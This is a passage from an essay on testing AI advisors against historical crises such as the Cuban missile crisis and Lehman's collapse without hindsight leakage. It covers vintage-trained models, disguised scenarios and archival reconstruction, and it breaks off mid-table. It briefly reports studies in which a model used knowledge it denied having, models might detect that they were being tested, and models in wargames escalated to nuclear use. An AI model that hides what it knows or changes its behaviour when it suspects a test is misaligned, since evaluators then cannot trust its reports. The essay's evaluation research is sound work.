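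The most direct comparison with current models comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in September. It has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A question might ask how an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922 would have judged Macaulay's influence on education. The researchers used two scoring methods. One, for models whose internal probabilities they could read, compared the probability a model gave the genuine historical answer with the probabilities it gave false or anachronistic ones. Talkie came first on this measure, with a Brier score of 0.157 (lower is better), ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B at 0.161 and Talkie's web-trained twin at 0.163.

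They also had models write answers freely, and here talkie did badly. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Filling gaps in a text | Writing in a given context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Much of talkie's lead in the first comparison comes from style, since a model trained on modern prose assigns a higher probability to modern wording. The lead shows that talkie has learned how people wrote, which matters to historians but is of little use to a president. Talkie also does not keep reliably to the date requested. On average, its free answers read as if someone had written them almost 13 years later.

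Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may be strong reasoning models that reflect on their own anachronisms, rather than models kept ignorant of the future. That may be right for a classroom, but it doesn't help with a backtest, because a model that can write like a diplomat of 1930 can still draw on what it learned about 1939.

An evaluator therefore has to choose between a capable advisor that knows how the crisis ended and a weak one that doesn't know but whose advice is hardly worth grading. If talkie gave poor advice on a crisis of the 1930s, we would learn that talkie is weak but almost nothing about the model a leader would consult.

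### What a weak model can still test

A model that has never read about the crisis is more useful for comparing methods than for judging advisors. Evans proposes this kind of comparison. The evaluator keeps the model fixed and varies what surrounds it, such as the prompt, the search tools or the training for forecasting. One version might have to start from how often similar standoffs led to war, and another might have several copies of the model argue before answering. The model's weakness lowers both scores, but hindsight doesn't affect the difference between them.

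The main risk is that a method which helps a weak model might do nothing for a strong one. The reverse could also happen, since a model that can't keep track of a long argument won't benefit from a debate. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether the better method stays better as models grow. Evaluators could then test that method on a current model, using questions whose answers became known only after the model was trained.

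Levine and colleagues plan to study how forecasting improves with larger models and worsens over longer horizons. They first measured the effect of model size on programming, which didn't exist in 1930. Given a few examples of Python code, vintage models could write only one-line programs or make small edits. In the best case, talkie reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Success rises slowly with model size. A steady trend in forecasting would be encouraging, but extending it from 13 billion parameters to a leading model would be a very long extrapolation.

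Evans also suggests passing some of a vintage model's tasks to a current one. This seems safe for arithmetic. Passing on a question such as whether Khrushchev was likely to retaliate in Berlin would defeat the purpose, because the current model's answer could contain the hindsight the evaluator had tried to exclude.

### What a 1962 model and a 2007 model would need

A very limited model with a 1962 cutoff already exists, since StoriesLM's dates run to 1963. But it has only 110 million parameters and is designed to analyse text rather than write it. The nearest guide for a model that could draft a memo comes from the talkie team, which estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. The team thinks this would be enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. A trillion tokens is no more than about 2% of the 50 trillion words Evans mentions,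 though a 1962 cutoff would add three more decades of newspapers and journals.

Copyright is probably a bigger obstacle than volume. The talkie team chose 1930 because American works published by then are now in the public domain. Copyright on works published in 1962 can last 95 years, so some will not enter the public domain until 2058. Many other copyrights from that time lapsed early because nobody renewed them, and US government publications were never protected, but someone would have to work out which texts are still protected.

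Talkie was trained mainly on English text because its developers wanted to check the sources themselves. A model for the missile crisis should also be trained on Russian and Spanish text, or its information about Moscow and Havana will come only from foreign reporting. Collections in other languages can be small. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), for example, assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, a tiny fraction of talkie's text.

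Secret material needs different treatment. A model trained on declassified records from both Washington and Moscow would know things about Khrushchev's deliberations that Kennedy did not. Evans makes a similar point about combining Western and Chinese texts that no scholar of the time had read together. The model should therefore receive American secrets only in the information package, and Soviet secrets not at all. The drawback is that it would see its first intelligence estimate during the test, without having learned how reliable such documents tend to be. The public text is also biased, because later generations chose what to preserve.

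A 2007 model is much easier to build than one for 1962. Arunkumar and colleagues used a ChronoGPT model for every year from 1999 to 2024, so a small one ending in December 2007 is available now. The text was mostly digital from the start, which avoids scanning errors, and English covers much of what an American official needed. A larger version would need a new source of dated web pages, because the collection behind PIT-4B begins in 2013. Most of the text would still be in copyright. The secret material would be confidential data on banks' debts and exposures, which again should go into the package, along with the news from January to August 2008 if the as-of date is 1 September. A 2007 model large enough to be worth testing could probably be built well before one for 1962.

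### If the clean advisor recommends an attack

If somebody built the 1962 model, it might advise Kennedy to bomb Cuba. Michael O'Hanlon's essay for Brookings gives reasons to expect this. Almost all of Kennedy's advisers wanted air strikes with conventional weapons. No sensor could confirm that the Soviet warheads were absent, so under the doctrine of the time the cautious course was to destroy the missiles before they became operational. O'Hanlon attributes Kennedy's restraint to his experience of combat in the Second World War and of the failed Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. Strikes could have led Soviet submarine commanders to use nuclear torpedoes, or Soviet troops to attack the American base at Guantanamo Bay.

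O'Hanlon's other examples come from 1983. In September, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because a real attack would have been far larger. In November, Soviet forces readied nuclear weapons during a NATO exercise, and an American general, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind. O'Hanlon doubts that a machine trained on standard procedure would have been so careful, though he concedes that a very good one might have been. The Petrov case seems to me the weakest of the three, because both superpowers planned for massive first strikes, and a model that knew the doctrine well could have drawn the same conclusion.

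O'Hanlon is writing about machines with the power to decide, but the same worry applies to an advisor. A recommendation to bomb could be a flaw of the test or a finding, depending on why the model made it. A language model learns to continue text as its writers would have. If most American writing on the subject in 1962 treated a Soviet base in Cuba as intolerable, a weak model may just repeat that view, and we would be learning about the text. It would be more worrying if larger models and better reasoning methods produced the same advice, along with a low estimate of the danger.

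An evaluator could test whether the advisor is weighing the risks by asking for the probability of Soviet retaliation separately from the recommendation, then changing the file and asking again. One version could state that nuclear warheads had already reached Cuba and that local commanders might use them. If the advisor is weighing the risks, its estimate should rise sharply. If it recommends the same strike with the same confidence, it is probably repeating doctrine.

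Even then, the result wouldn't show that current models are reckless. They were trained on decades of argument about why the strike was dangerous, and a leader facing a new nuclear standoff would want an advisor to use those lessons. The clean model's failure would matter most for a crisis without a close precedent, where current models can also draw on little besides what officials and commentators already believe.

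## Does disguising a crisis stop a model from recognising it?

To test a current model on a crisis it has read about, an evaluator can write a disguised case, changing the names, places and dates in the documents in the hope that the model won't recognise the original. The model keeps all its ability, and the evaluator doesn't have to train a new one. Researchers who studied human decisions used this idea before language models existed, because they had the same problem with participants who had read history books.

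### Disguised conflicts in studies of people

*An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (Hermann and Hermann, 1967) describes two trial runs of a political game based on the crisis of July 1914. In the summer of 1961, students at Northwestern University played the leaders of unnamed states. They received a short international history, a personality sketch of the real official whose place they were taking, and diplomatic messages from 1914 with the identifying details masked.

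The disguise did not fool everyone. After the game, participants ticked the historical events they thought it resembled. Most ticked several, so the researchers could not tell how much more it resembled 1914 than, say, Hitler's ultimatum to Poland. Six of the nine messengers, who carried notes between the governments, saw a similarity to the First World War. Hermann and Hermann suggest that the messengers noticed more because they saw events as a whole. This is a bad sign for tests on models, because an advisor that reads a complete file also sees events as a whole.

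J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, tested predictions through five exercises in which people acted out recent disputes between organisations whose identities he had concealed (Knowledge at Wharton, *role playing as a forecasting tool*). Kesten Green then compared several ways of forecasting real conflicts in a 2002 experiment, summarised in *Role Play Works*. Participants read about a conflict and chose the most likely decision from a list. On the five conflicts where the parties interacted, game theorists were right 28% of the time and university students 27%. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) notes that 28% is no better than chance. When students played the parties and argued out the dispute, 61% of their predictions were right.

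Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, found similar results across eight conflicts. The game theorists got 31% of their 102 forecasts right, and students working unaided got 32% of 357. Forecasts made by acting out the conflicts were right 62% of the time, out of 105. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds a method called structured analogies, in which forecasters work from similar past conflicts. Those forecasts were right 45% of the time.

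In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) extended the work to nine conflicts. Groups of novices who acted out the roles were right 60% of the time. Green and Armstrong also collected 208 forecasts from naval postgraduates and other students who were asked only to imagine the other side's point of view. They recommend acting out the conflict instead.

The unaided forecasters' low scores suggest that few of them recognised the conflicts and knew how they ended, since they would otherwise have beaten chance easily. The students who acted out the same conflicts are therefore unlikely to have done well by remembering the result. But people may fail to recognise a conflict because they never read about it, and a language model has read about far more conflicts than any student.

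### Hiding a name from a model

The simplest disguise is to remove the names. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) did this with about 310,000 news headlines. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for a company's share price, and simulated buying the share on good news and betting against it on bad news. They then replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah" and repeated the exercise. Because a headline about a new iPhone reveals that the company is Apple, they also replaced the names of each company's best-known products, which they found in a Google database.

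The table shows average daily returns in hundredths of a percentage point, before trading costs.

| Headlines | Company named | Company hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, before GPT-3.5's cutoff | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| Thomson Reuters, before the cutoff | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Collected from the web, after the cutoff | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, after the cutoff | 6.1 | 12.2 |

Before the cutoff, the named headlines did worse than those with names hidden, though only the Thomson Reuters difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, since the model might remember what the shares did next. They conclude that general knowledge about a company distracts the model from the headline's content. For example, GPT-3.5 called Pfizer's $160 billion offer for Allergan bad news for Allergan, whose shares rose 6%. The model may have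 been drawing on the deal's collapse six months later. With Allergan's name hidden, it called the offer good news.

This shows that names affect a model's answer, but not that hiding them prevents recognition. The disguised headline still named Pfizer and gave the price, which together identify Allergan. Another headline omitted "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but kept "Halo Infinite", the title of a Microsoft game.

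Researchers still use this kind of disguise. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes swapping the names in a text, and *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) replaces the names of companies, subsidiaries and products with codes before a backtest. But the evidence is against relying on such disguises. GPT-4 could usually identify the companies in the earnings calls Sarkar and Vafa studied, even without the names. According to Gao and colleagues, Lopez-Lira and his co-authors also found that masking did not prevent recall, because models can reconstruct names and dates from the rest of the text.

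A more thorough method, called "entity neutering", also rewrites the text. A seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile describes how one model masks the names and repeatedly paraphrases the article until an independent model can't identify the company. In a sample of more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models then identified the company no more often than chance. So a thorough enough disguise can work when thousands of companies publish similar news. Paraphrasing alone can't disguise the Cuban Missile Crisis, because very few governments have discovered nuclear missiles on a nearby island.

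In *War and Peace (WarAgent)*, Hua, Fan and colleagues (2023) had models play the great powers in 1914, but hid the countries' names and altered minor facts. World war broke out in all seven runs with GPT-4. To test whether such results came from memory, they further trained GPT-3.5 on 108 examples of an invented history in which the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand did not lead to war. Its simulations still ended in world war, and Hua and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was not relying on memorised history.

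The experiment can't settle whether the disguise stopped GPT-3.5 from recognising the crisis. A hundred or so examples are unlikely to outweigh everything the model had already learned about the war. And if the disguise worked, nothing would have led the model to apply its new history of Austria-Hungary to an unnamed country.

In another, more informative comparison, GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 saw the real names and were told to reproduce history. All three scored 97 out of 100 on how closely their alliances matched the real ones, compared with 78, 61 and 43 respectively when the crisis was disguised. The models were evidently not just reciting the alliances of 1914 in the disguised version, although the instruction to reproduce history probably accounts for some of the difference. These models also date from 2023, and a current one would much more easily identify an island state with large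 colonies and a navy bigger than the next two combined as Britain.

### Three depths of disguise

Any current model will almost certainly recognise the Cuban missile crisis in Kennedy's file, even with the names changed. In a disguised version, the president of Arden might learn from aerial photographs that a rival power, Velmar, is secretly installing nuclear missiles on an island 90 miles off Arden's coast. Arden can bomb the sites, invade, blockade the island or approach Velmar privately.

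A deeper disguise also changes the period and technology. Arden and Velmar become mountain powers without aircraft or nuclear weapons, but each can flood the other's cities by breaching dams. Velmar protects a small valley state above Arden's capital, and Arden's scouts report that Velmar's engineers are secretly placing explosives in a dam there. Arden can shell the site, occupy the valley, close the only road for bringing in more explosives, or approach Velmar privately. If Arden attacks, Velmar may seize an isolated town that Arden has promised to defend, as the Soviet Union might have seized West Berlin.

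A search for "missile" or "island" would not connect this case with Cuba, but a strong model may still notice the similarity. The rewriting also lowers the stakes, because a flood can destroy a city but not a civilisation. Arden's government might reasonably take a risk that Kennedy should not have taken, so the evaluator can't assume that good advice on one case is good advice on the other.

A structural twin keeps the incentives and most of the information from the original crisis. The version that matters here also changes a decisive fact so that the remembered answer is wrong. Suppose the file on the dam now contains an intercepted order telling the engineers to breach the dam if Arden closes the road, and a reliable report that Velmar will withdraw if Arden quietly dismantles a similar site of its own. Closing the road, the counterpart of Kennedy's blockade, would now probably cause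 the disaster. An advisor that reads the file carefully should recommend quietly dismantling the site, while one that repeats the lesson of 1962 will recommend closing the road.

Twins can expose a reliance on memory even when the disguise fails. The evaluator asks for the probability that Velmar will withdraw if Arden closes the road, both in the original dam case and in the twin. Suppose the evidence in the twin justifies 10%, but the advisor forecasts 55%. Under Zhang and Stadie's simple model of leakage, memory of the blockade's success has moved the forecast halfway from 10% to 100%. This is only a rough estimate, because an advisor that missed the intercepted order would make the same mistake without any memory of the outcome.

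Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a strong model could recognise Cuba, notice that the intercepted order changes the situation, and answer correctly. That would show that the model uses the evidence in the file, but its forecast on the original case could still depend heavily on knowing that Khrushchev backed down.

### How to check for recognition

An evaluator can ask the model which historical event a case most resembles. The question should come after the model has given its advice, and in a separate conversation, because asking it beforehand would prompt the model to look for a match. It should also be open-ended. Hermann and Hermann gave their participants a list of events and later suspected that it had led more of them to mention the First World War.

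A model can name the right event without recognising it, because it may answer "the Cuban missile crisis" for almost any nuclear standoff. The evaluator therefore needs a baseline from invented crises that aren't based on a particular event. If the model names Cuba in 18 of 20 attempts on the disguised case and in 5 of 20 on the invented ones, it has very probably recognised the disguised case. If the rates are similar, naming Cuba is weak evidence of recognition.

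The evaluator next compares the model's advice on the case and on its twin, discards any case the model reliably names, and treats a case as suspect if the altered fact doesn't change the advice. For instance, an advisor may fail to name Cuba but recommend closing the road in both versions, with the same confidence and for the same reasons.

Even if a model says it doesn't recognise a disguised case, the case may not be a fair test. A model can use knowledge that it denies having, as GPT-5 did in Qian and colleagues' test, so its denial is weak evidence that it doesn't know the case. It may also work out that it is being tested, even if it can't tell which crisis the evaluator has used. Discarding recognised cases leaves mostly obscure ones. That may be acceptable for comparing advisors, but the missile crisis and the collapse of Lehman Brothers would probably be among the first discarded.

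### Crises with no original

An evaluator can avoid the problem by inventing the crisis, so the model has no outcome to remember. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. He based the states loosely on the Cold War. One has better technology, and the other has stronger conventional forces and a leadership that tolerates risk.

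On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal did not have to match the action. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and notified only the side whose action it had replaced.

Payne varied the scenarios to see whether the models adapted to the situation or behaved the same way regardless. Some scenarios tested an alliance, some set a deadline, and others threatened a regime's survival. Researchers can't vary a single historical crisis in this way without making it no longer historical. Payne adds that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

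Behaviour did depend heavily on the situation. Claude won all its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but only 33% when there was one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and 75% with one, because it was passive in open-ended games and escalated suddenly as time ran out. Each percentage is based on only four to eight games, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact figures.

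The results on escalation are more worrying. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the models used battlefield nuclear weapons in almost all the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in about three-quarters. Deliberate strategic bombing of cities happened only once. When one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever used the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

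That last result bears on whether the models recognised the crisis. Kennedy settled the real one partly by promising not to invade Cuba and by privately agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. If the models had treated the games as a repeat of 1962, they would probably have offered at least a few small concessions. The abstract setting may have kept them from applying that lesson, or they may have recalled it but rejected concessions as unlikely to help them win. In either case, winning a game is a poor measure of good advice, since a government may prefer a modest loss to a victory that required nuclear weapons.

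*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measures which courses of action a model tends to choose, and the researchers state that it has no ground truth. They started from 400 scenarios written by experts, with 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The scenarios first refer to "Actor A" and "Actor B", and a program then substitutes real countries where they fit, which gives 66,473 questions. Each question offers the model two or three courses of action.

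The CSIS study tested seven models from 2024 or earlier. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama 3.1 8B recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Country names also affected the advice. CSIS's summary of the study, *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, reports that all the models were more likely to advise the United States, Britain and France to escalate than to give Russia or China the same advice.

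CSIS calls this a bias, and it may be one, but an option that is sensible for a country with a large navy and many allies may be foolish for one without them. The method is useful for disguised cases because an evaluator can put different countries into the same text and find out how much of a recommendation depends on the name alone.

### What a disguise takes away

A disguise deep enough to prevent recognition may also remove the history and personalities that good advice depends on. Kennedy's advisers had to judge Khrushchev himself, given his threats over Berlin and his government's denials about missiles in Cuba. In a disguised version, a private assurance from "the ruler of Velmar" is hard to interpret unless the model knows how reliable his earlier assurances were.

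The best evidence for this objection comes from finance. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls and estimate the chance that the credit-rating agency S&P would downgrade the company within a year. The model read each call in its original form and in two anonymised forms, one of which used the masking and paraphrasing of entity neutering. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it could not have remembered the downgrades. Its predictions were still clearly better with the original text. When both kinds of score were included in one regression, only the score from the original text remained significant.

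They give the example of a company that plans to lay off 10,000 employees. This is probably bad news at a struggling retailer and may be good news at a profitable technology company. After anonymisation, both announcements become "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees".

Wu and colleagues describe the loss with a simple equation. Let R be the score from the original text and A the score from the anonymised text, both standardised and free of leakage. Then

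A = ρR + u,

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores and u is whatever the anonymised score contains that is unrelated to R. If u contains nothing useful for predicting the outcome, A explains only ρ² as much of the variation in outcomes as R does. With a correlation of 0.7, a little over half of the explanatory power is gone.

They also asked the model to quote the passage behind its judgment on each of ten credit-risk factors. About 41% of the loss arose because the model no longer cited the same evidence, and the other 59% because it cited the same passage but drew a different conclusion. Even if an evaluator kept every important fact in the disguised file on Cuba, the advisor might still misread those facts without the background.

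An evaluator could restore the background in disguised form, as Hermann and Hermann did with their personality sketches. They could explain, for example, that Velmar's ruler, who stands in for Khrushchev, has twice threatened the isolated town and twice backed down. This gives an adviser much of what it needs, but every added detail makes the original crisis easier to recognise. The evaluator also has to decide how to describe Khrushchev, and if they know that he backed down in 1962, they may describe him as a man who tends to back down.

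Some evidence supports deep disguise. According to the seminar abstract, sentiment from neutered and original articles agreed more than 90% of the time when the company was no longer identifiable. But judging whether an article is good or bad news is easier than predicting a downgrade, and much easier than advising a president. Glasserman and Lin's results suggest that removing names can even help by removing a distraction. But they used GPT-3.5, and Wu and colleagues found a loss with GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini as well.

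The objection is weaker when the aim is to compare advisors, because they all work from the same limited file. An evaluator could fairly conclude that one reasons better than another from the evidence provided. But the ranking might change if both had the full history, because an advisor's strength may be its knowledge of particular leaders.

An evaluator can also measure how the disguise itself affects a model's forecasts by choosing a crisis that began after the model's training and giving it both the real file and a disguised one. The model can't remember the outcome in either case, so any difference in forecast quality comes from the rewriting. If the disguised forecasts are much worse, a poor score on a disguised version of the Cuban missile crisis may be due more to the disguise than to the advisor's ability.

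## What did the decision-makers know at the time?

The information package given to an AI advisor should contain only what had reached the decision-makers by the as-of date. Removing everything written after that date isn't enough, because some earlier documents never reached them. While Kennedy's advisers debated an invasion of Cuba, for example, Soviet papers in Moscow already described the nuclear weapons that a landing force would have faced.

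For each fact, a historian has to establish whether it was public, whether anyone in the government knew it, and whether the leader knew it. Governments hold a lot of information that their leaders never see, and a leader may know something that almost nobody else in the government knows.

### Washington on 27 October 1962

Saturday 27 October, eleven days after Kennedy learned of the missiles, is a good day to examine. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that publishes declassified documents, calls that evening the most dangerous moment of the crisis. In the morning, a letter from Khrushchev demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. In the afternoon, a U.S. U-2 spy plane was shot down over Cuba and its pilot killed. The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962)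 covers the 4 p.m. meeting of the ExComm, Kennedy's group of senior advisers. It records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a major air strike on Monday and an invasion seven days later, unless the Soviets disabled the missiles immediately.

Kennedy secretly taped the ExComm's meetings. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later transcribed the tapes for 27 October, and Bundy and Blight (1987) published the transcript with notes. The tapes are the best evidence of what people said, but a historian needs the papers that circulated that day to establish what each person had read beforehand.

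The CIA's *Supplement 7 to Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba* (1962), issued at 2 a.m., reported 33 medium-range missiles and listed five of the six launch sites as fully operational. Analysts still had no positive evidence of nuclear weapons in Cuba. At 10 a.m., according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), CIA director John McCone highlighted information from the first two pages of a CIA memorandum. The government had the information on the later pages, but an evaluator can't assume that Kennedy knew it.

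*Foreign Relations of the United States*, the government's published documentary history, shows how much other information was circulating. Its list of papers for the day, the State Department's *October 27, 1962*, includes notes of a Joint Chiefs' briefing on Soviet military personnel in Cuba, though this doesn't mean Kennedy heard the briefing.

The table covers four facts that would affect almost any judgment of the options that day.

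| Fact | Who knew on 27 October | What Kennedy had | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba | Soviet leaders and commanders | A report of one launcher that could fire nuclear or conventional rockets | January 1992 |
| About 42,000 Soviet troops in Cuba | Soviet leaders and commanders | Official estimates of 8,000–10,000 as of 22 October | 1988 |
| A nuclear torpedo on submarine B-59 | The Soviet navy and the submarine's officers | Reports of submarines near the blockade line | Widely known from October 2002 |
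| A private assurance that US missiles would leave Turkey | Kennedy, a few advisers and, by that evening, the Soviet ambassador | Full knowledge, since he authorised it | Partly in 1969, as part of a deal in 1989 |

Tactical nuclear weapons are short-range and meant for use on or near a battlefield. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the Soviet deployment, revealed their presence in Cuba at a conference in Havana in January 1992. According to the History News Network, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was so shocked that he suspected a mistranslation.

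American intelligence had seen part of this. Photographs from 25 October showed a launcher for the Luna, which the Americans called the Frog. Kennedy's daily briefing, the CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist 27 October 1962* (1962), reported the launcher and noted that its rocket could carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. American planners discounted the possibility that tactical warheads were on the island. Analysts also mistook the nuclear cruise missiles, which could have destroyed the American base at Guantanamo Bay, for conventional coastal-defence missiles.

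The package should therefore include the sentence about the Frog and the mistaken identification, but leave out the warheads. If an advisor read about the launcher and warned of nuclear weapons on the beaches, it could be showing excellent judgment or remembering the 1992 disclosure. The warning would have mattered a great deal, since Soviet forces would in all likelihood have used these weapons against an American landing, according to the National Security Archive. The evidence is less direct than this conclusion suggests. Gribkov said that commanders had received oral permission, but the defence minister never signed the draft order, and on 27 October Moscow forbade any use without its approval.

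A single troop figure can give the advisor information that the decision-makers lacked. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*, Raymond Garthoff, who had worked on the crisis at the State Department, lists the official American estimates of Soviet troops in Cuba. They rose from 4,500 on 3 October to 8,000–10,000 by 22 October, and reached 22,000 only in a retrospective estimate in early 1963. Soviet sources later gave Garthoff the figure of 42,000. If an evaluator's background note mentions "some 40,000 Soviet troops", the advisor will be planning against a force at least four times the size of the 22 October estimate.

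The evidence about B-59 is less certain. The State Department's *Memorandum prepared for the NSC Executive Committee, October 27* (1962) reports three Soviet submarines on the surface inside or near the blockade line but does not mention nuclear torpedoes. The CIA's *The Crisis USSR/Cuba* (1962), dated the next day, adds a possible fourth. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) describes another submarine that the US Navy forced to the surface on 31 October without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

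B-59 came up at night to recharge its batteries and found American destroyers around it and aircraft overhead. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, described the encounter in 1997, but the History News Network notes that his account appeared in English only much later. The National Security Archive reports that the submarine commanders tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years, until a conference in Havana in October 2002. Vadim Orlov, another crew member, recalled that the captain had ordered his men to assemble the nuclear torpedo, a claim the National Security Archive calls controversial.

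Whether or not Orlov is right, the torpedo has to stay out of the package, and the evaluator's questions shouldn't hint at it either.

### How memoirs misled later accounts

President Kennedy knew about the assurance on Turkey, but most of his advisers did not. After the 4 p.m. meeting formally ended, Vice President Lyndon Johnson asked why the United States wasn't prepared to trade its missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. That evening, a smaller group that didn't include Johnson met in the president's office. They agreed that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, should tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey once the crisis was over.

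An as-of date is therefore too coarse for this case, and an evaluator needs to specify the hour and whose knowledge the package should reflect. The assurance didn't exist at 4 p.m., but by 9 p.m. it belonged in a package for the president. It did not belong in one for General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, because he had not been at the smaller meeting.

The people who were there disagreed about who knew. Bundy wrote that nine people did. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, remembered six, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, named five. Dobrynin reported in his cable to Moscow that night that Robert Kennedy had said only two or three people knew besides himself and his brother.

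Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969 after his death, misled readers about the missiles in Turkey. In it, he tells Dobrynin that there can be no "quid pro quo" on Turkey, but that the missiles will probably be gone soon anyway. In January 1989, Sorensen admitted that he had edited the book and removed a passage from the underlying diary that was "very explicit" about the missiles being part of the deal. According to Dobrynin's cable, which the National Security Archive presents alongside these accounts, Robert Kennedy said that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty over Turkey and would need four or five months to withdraw the missiles, but could say nothing about it in public.

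Other former officials were only slightly more candid. Twenty years after the crisis, several of them acknowledged the assurance in a *Time* essay, *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, but denied that it was a "deal". *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) explains that insiders sympathetic to Kennedy dominated the early histories, which portrayed an American victory through brilliant crisis management. Many readers will have learned from them that firmness worked without a concession. A model trained only on text up to 1980 would probably have learned the same thing, and an evaluator testing it on a crisis of that year should not correct the mistake, because officials in 1980 mostly believed it too.

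Soviet memoirs are no more reliable. Khrushchev recalled a report that the American military might overthrow the president. Dobrynin's cable contains a milder remark, that some of the generals were "itching for a fight". Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or deliberately misused it.

A genuine government document can also mislead. When the United States withdrew its Jupiter missiles from Turkey and Italy, the State Department told its embassies to avoid a "fallacious comparison" with the Soviet withdrawal from Cuba, according to the National Security Archive. A historian with only those instructions would conclude that the two withdrawals were unrelated. Moscow cooperated in the secrecy. In a later cable published by the National Security Archive, Dobrynin assured Robert Kennedy that the Soviet government considered the understanding strictly secret.

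A memoir is still useful for finding out where to look. But before adding a claim from one to the package, an evaluator should find a recording or document from that day that supports it.

### The Federal Reserve in September 2008

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee met on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The Fed published the transcript in February 2014. The chairman, Ben Bernanke, arrived late and reported "very significant stresses" in the markets and growing concern about the insurer AIG, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts detail Fed's struggles amid 2008 financial crisis* (2014). David Stockton, the Fed's top forecaster, said he saw no significant change in the basic outlook. His staff still expected growth to pick up very gradually over the next year, according to Treasury & Risk's *How quantitative easing came to be* (2014).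 The committee left its main interest rate at 2%.

Janet Yellen, then head of the San Francisco Fed, gave a forecast similar to the staff's but saw the risks as "decidedly skewed to the downside", as quoted in City A.M.'s *What Fed chair Yellen was saying the day after Lehman went bust*. By the end of October, officials had become much gloomier. Timothy Geithner, head of the New York Fed, told the committee on 28–29 October that his bank expected a recession, according to a Federal Reserve (2008) transcript.

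The dates on the papers help explain the calm on 16 September. A Federal Reserve staff briefing book (2008) is dated 11 September, and its chart of Lehman's share price stops that day. The New York Fed's *FRBNY Blackbook* (2008), which contained a central forecast and alternative scenarios, is dated 12 September. Only the charts in the Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee September 16, 2008 Presentation Materials* (2008) run to 15 September. The committee was largely working from analysis written before Lehman failed, and a package for that morning should reproduce that lag.

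The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of Federal Open Market Committee, September 16, 2008* (2008) describe the economy using only information available at the meeting, according to the accompanying release. But the Fed published them on 7 October, after three weeks of panic, and a writer could follow this rule and still choose what to emphasise with later events in mind. The briefing books are therefore safer. The transcript is useful for checking what officials understood, but an advisor that reads all of it will also learn what they decided.

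### Why economic data must be taken as first published

Statistical agencies keep revising their figures, so a modern database can give an advisor numbers that nobody had at the time. *Real GDP Declines 3.8 Percent in Fourth Quarter* (2009) gave the first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes official figures for US output. *Gross Domestic Product, Fourth Quarter 2008 (preliminary)* (2009) gave the second, and another BEA release (2009) gave the third a month later. Treasury & Risk reported the last figure in the table in 2014.

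| Estimate | Published | Change in US output, fourth quarter of 2008 (annual rate) |
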